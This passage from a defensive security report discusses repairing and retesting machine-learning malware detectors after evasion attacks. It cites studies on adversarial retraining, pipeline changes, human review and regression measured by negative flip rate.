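| Retrain the model | Add correctly labelled altered malware to the training data | Worse detection of other malware | After every retraining |
| Change the pipeline | Send files of uncertain type to several scanners | Delay, computing costs and more false alarms | After a change to any stage, threshold or timeout |
| Limit the model's authority | Let an assistant recommend closing an alert but not close it | Less time saved | After a change to its permissions, tools or connected systems |
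| Add a human check | Have an analyst approve some of the dismissals | Staff time and careless approvals | After a change to staffing, workload or the information shown |

Retraining can leave the product open to attacks missing from the training data. Li and colleagues also attacked their detector by directly changing the numbers it received. Training on this attack greatly reduced its success rate but left MalGuise about as effective as before. After training on MalGuise, the other attack still succeeded 100% of the time. MalGuise matters more for a product because it modifies the malware file itself.

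The strength of the attack also matters. Versions trained only on small changes to the numbers failed between 76% and almost 100% of the time against larger changes. A vendor that retests with only the attacks it used for training may therefore overestimate how well the repair works.

Herzog and colleagues tested detectors against attackers who kept adapting as the vendor retrained. Every month, each detector learned from 400 newly labelled apps, and attackers altered every malicious app using full knowledge of the current model. Attacks on the unrestricted model succeeded 24.5% of the time when its training included altered apps, compared with 96.5% when it didn't. Including altered apps didn't help the older DREBIN detector, and attacks on it succeeded every time.

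In a harder test, the attackers kept altering each app until the model was also too confident to select it for labelling. The unrestricted model's F1 score fell from 36.7% in the easier test to 30.3%, while MalSets scored 38.4% in both. MalSets is therefore about 2 to 8 percentage points better if attackers alter every app, but about 10 points worse if they alter none. To choose between them, a vendor needs to estimate how much of the malware it receives has been altered.

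A vendor can fix a fault by changing the pipeline rather than the model. In the email example, keeping the later control and sending every unidentified file to all the scanners could help even if the router remained easy to fool. But each additional scanner can raise its own false alarms, so the vendor has to test for those as well as for the attack. The Cylance and Gmail repairs changed both the model and the data it received, so they also needed tests of ordinary accuracy.

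Limiting an assistant's permissions can prevent harmful actions but not misleading answers, so testers need to check both the permissions and the decisions people make after reading those answers.

How well a human check works depends on the analysts' workload. An analyst who catches most false dismissals in a queue of 50 alerts may catch few in a queue of 2,000. Testers should therefore measure the check at a realistic workload, including any false alarms that other repairs have added. They should also mix known attacks into the queue without telling the analysts which alerts they are.

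### Regression tests and later updates

An update can improve a detector's average score while making it miss some malware it used to catch. Suppose the old version detects 900 of 1,000 malicious files. If the new version detects 60 of the 100 files the old one missed but misses 40 that the old one caught, its total rises to 920 even though customers lose protection against those 40 files.

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) calls this security regression and measures it with the negative flip rate, the share of files that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The rate here is 4%. Subtracting the 6% of files that the old model got wrong and the new one classifies correctly gives −2%, which corresponds to the two-point gain in detection. The average would be the same if the update had corrected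 20 mistakes and made no new ones.

In experiments with several ways of updating Android malware detectors, up to 3% to 6% of malware went from detected to missed after an update. Adding a training penalty for departing from the old model's correct answers reduced such regressions by up to half, while detection remained competitive in most cases.

If a new model misses malware that the old one caught (a negative flip), the product may still catch that exact file with a signature. A regression test should therefore include variants of known malware and record the product's final decision on each one.

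Resistance to attack can regress in the same way. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes files that the old model classified correctly even under attack but that attackers can get the new model to misclassify. Retesting with unaltered files wouldn't reveal these regressions.

A practical retest has three parts:

- Replay earlier successful attacks, including some that the vendor has kept out of the training data.
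- Run ordinary malicious and harmless files to measure missed detections and false alarms.
- Give testers time to develop new attacks against the repair, with details of how it works.

Software can run the first two after every update and compare the results file by file. The third takes more effort, so a vendor might reserve it for changes to the model, the pipeline or the product's permissions. A minor signature update may need only the automated tests, but a new language model needs new attacks even if its instructions stay the same.

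A product also needs retesting after the vendor changes it to save money. Ponte and colleagues reduced training costs by using earlier stages to filter the data for later models. The system detected ordinary malware almost as well, but training on less data made it easier to evade.

A different model may also respond very differently to an old attack. In a check by Li and colleagues, the MalGuise attack evaded an older detector more than 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for the detector they were studying. A vendor that replaced the older detector with the other could see a large improvement against MalGuise without learning how the new model handles attacks designed for it.
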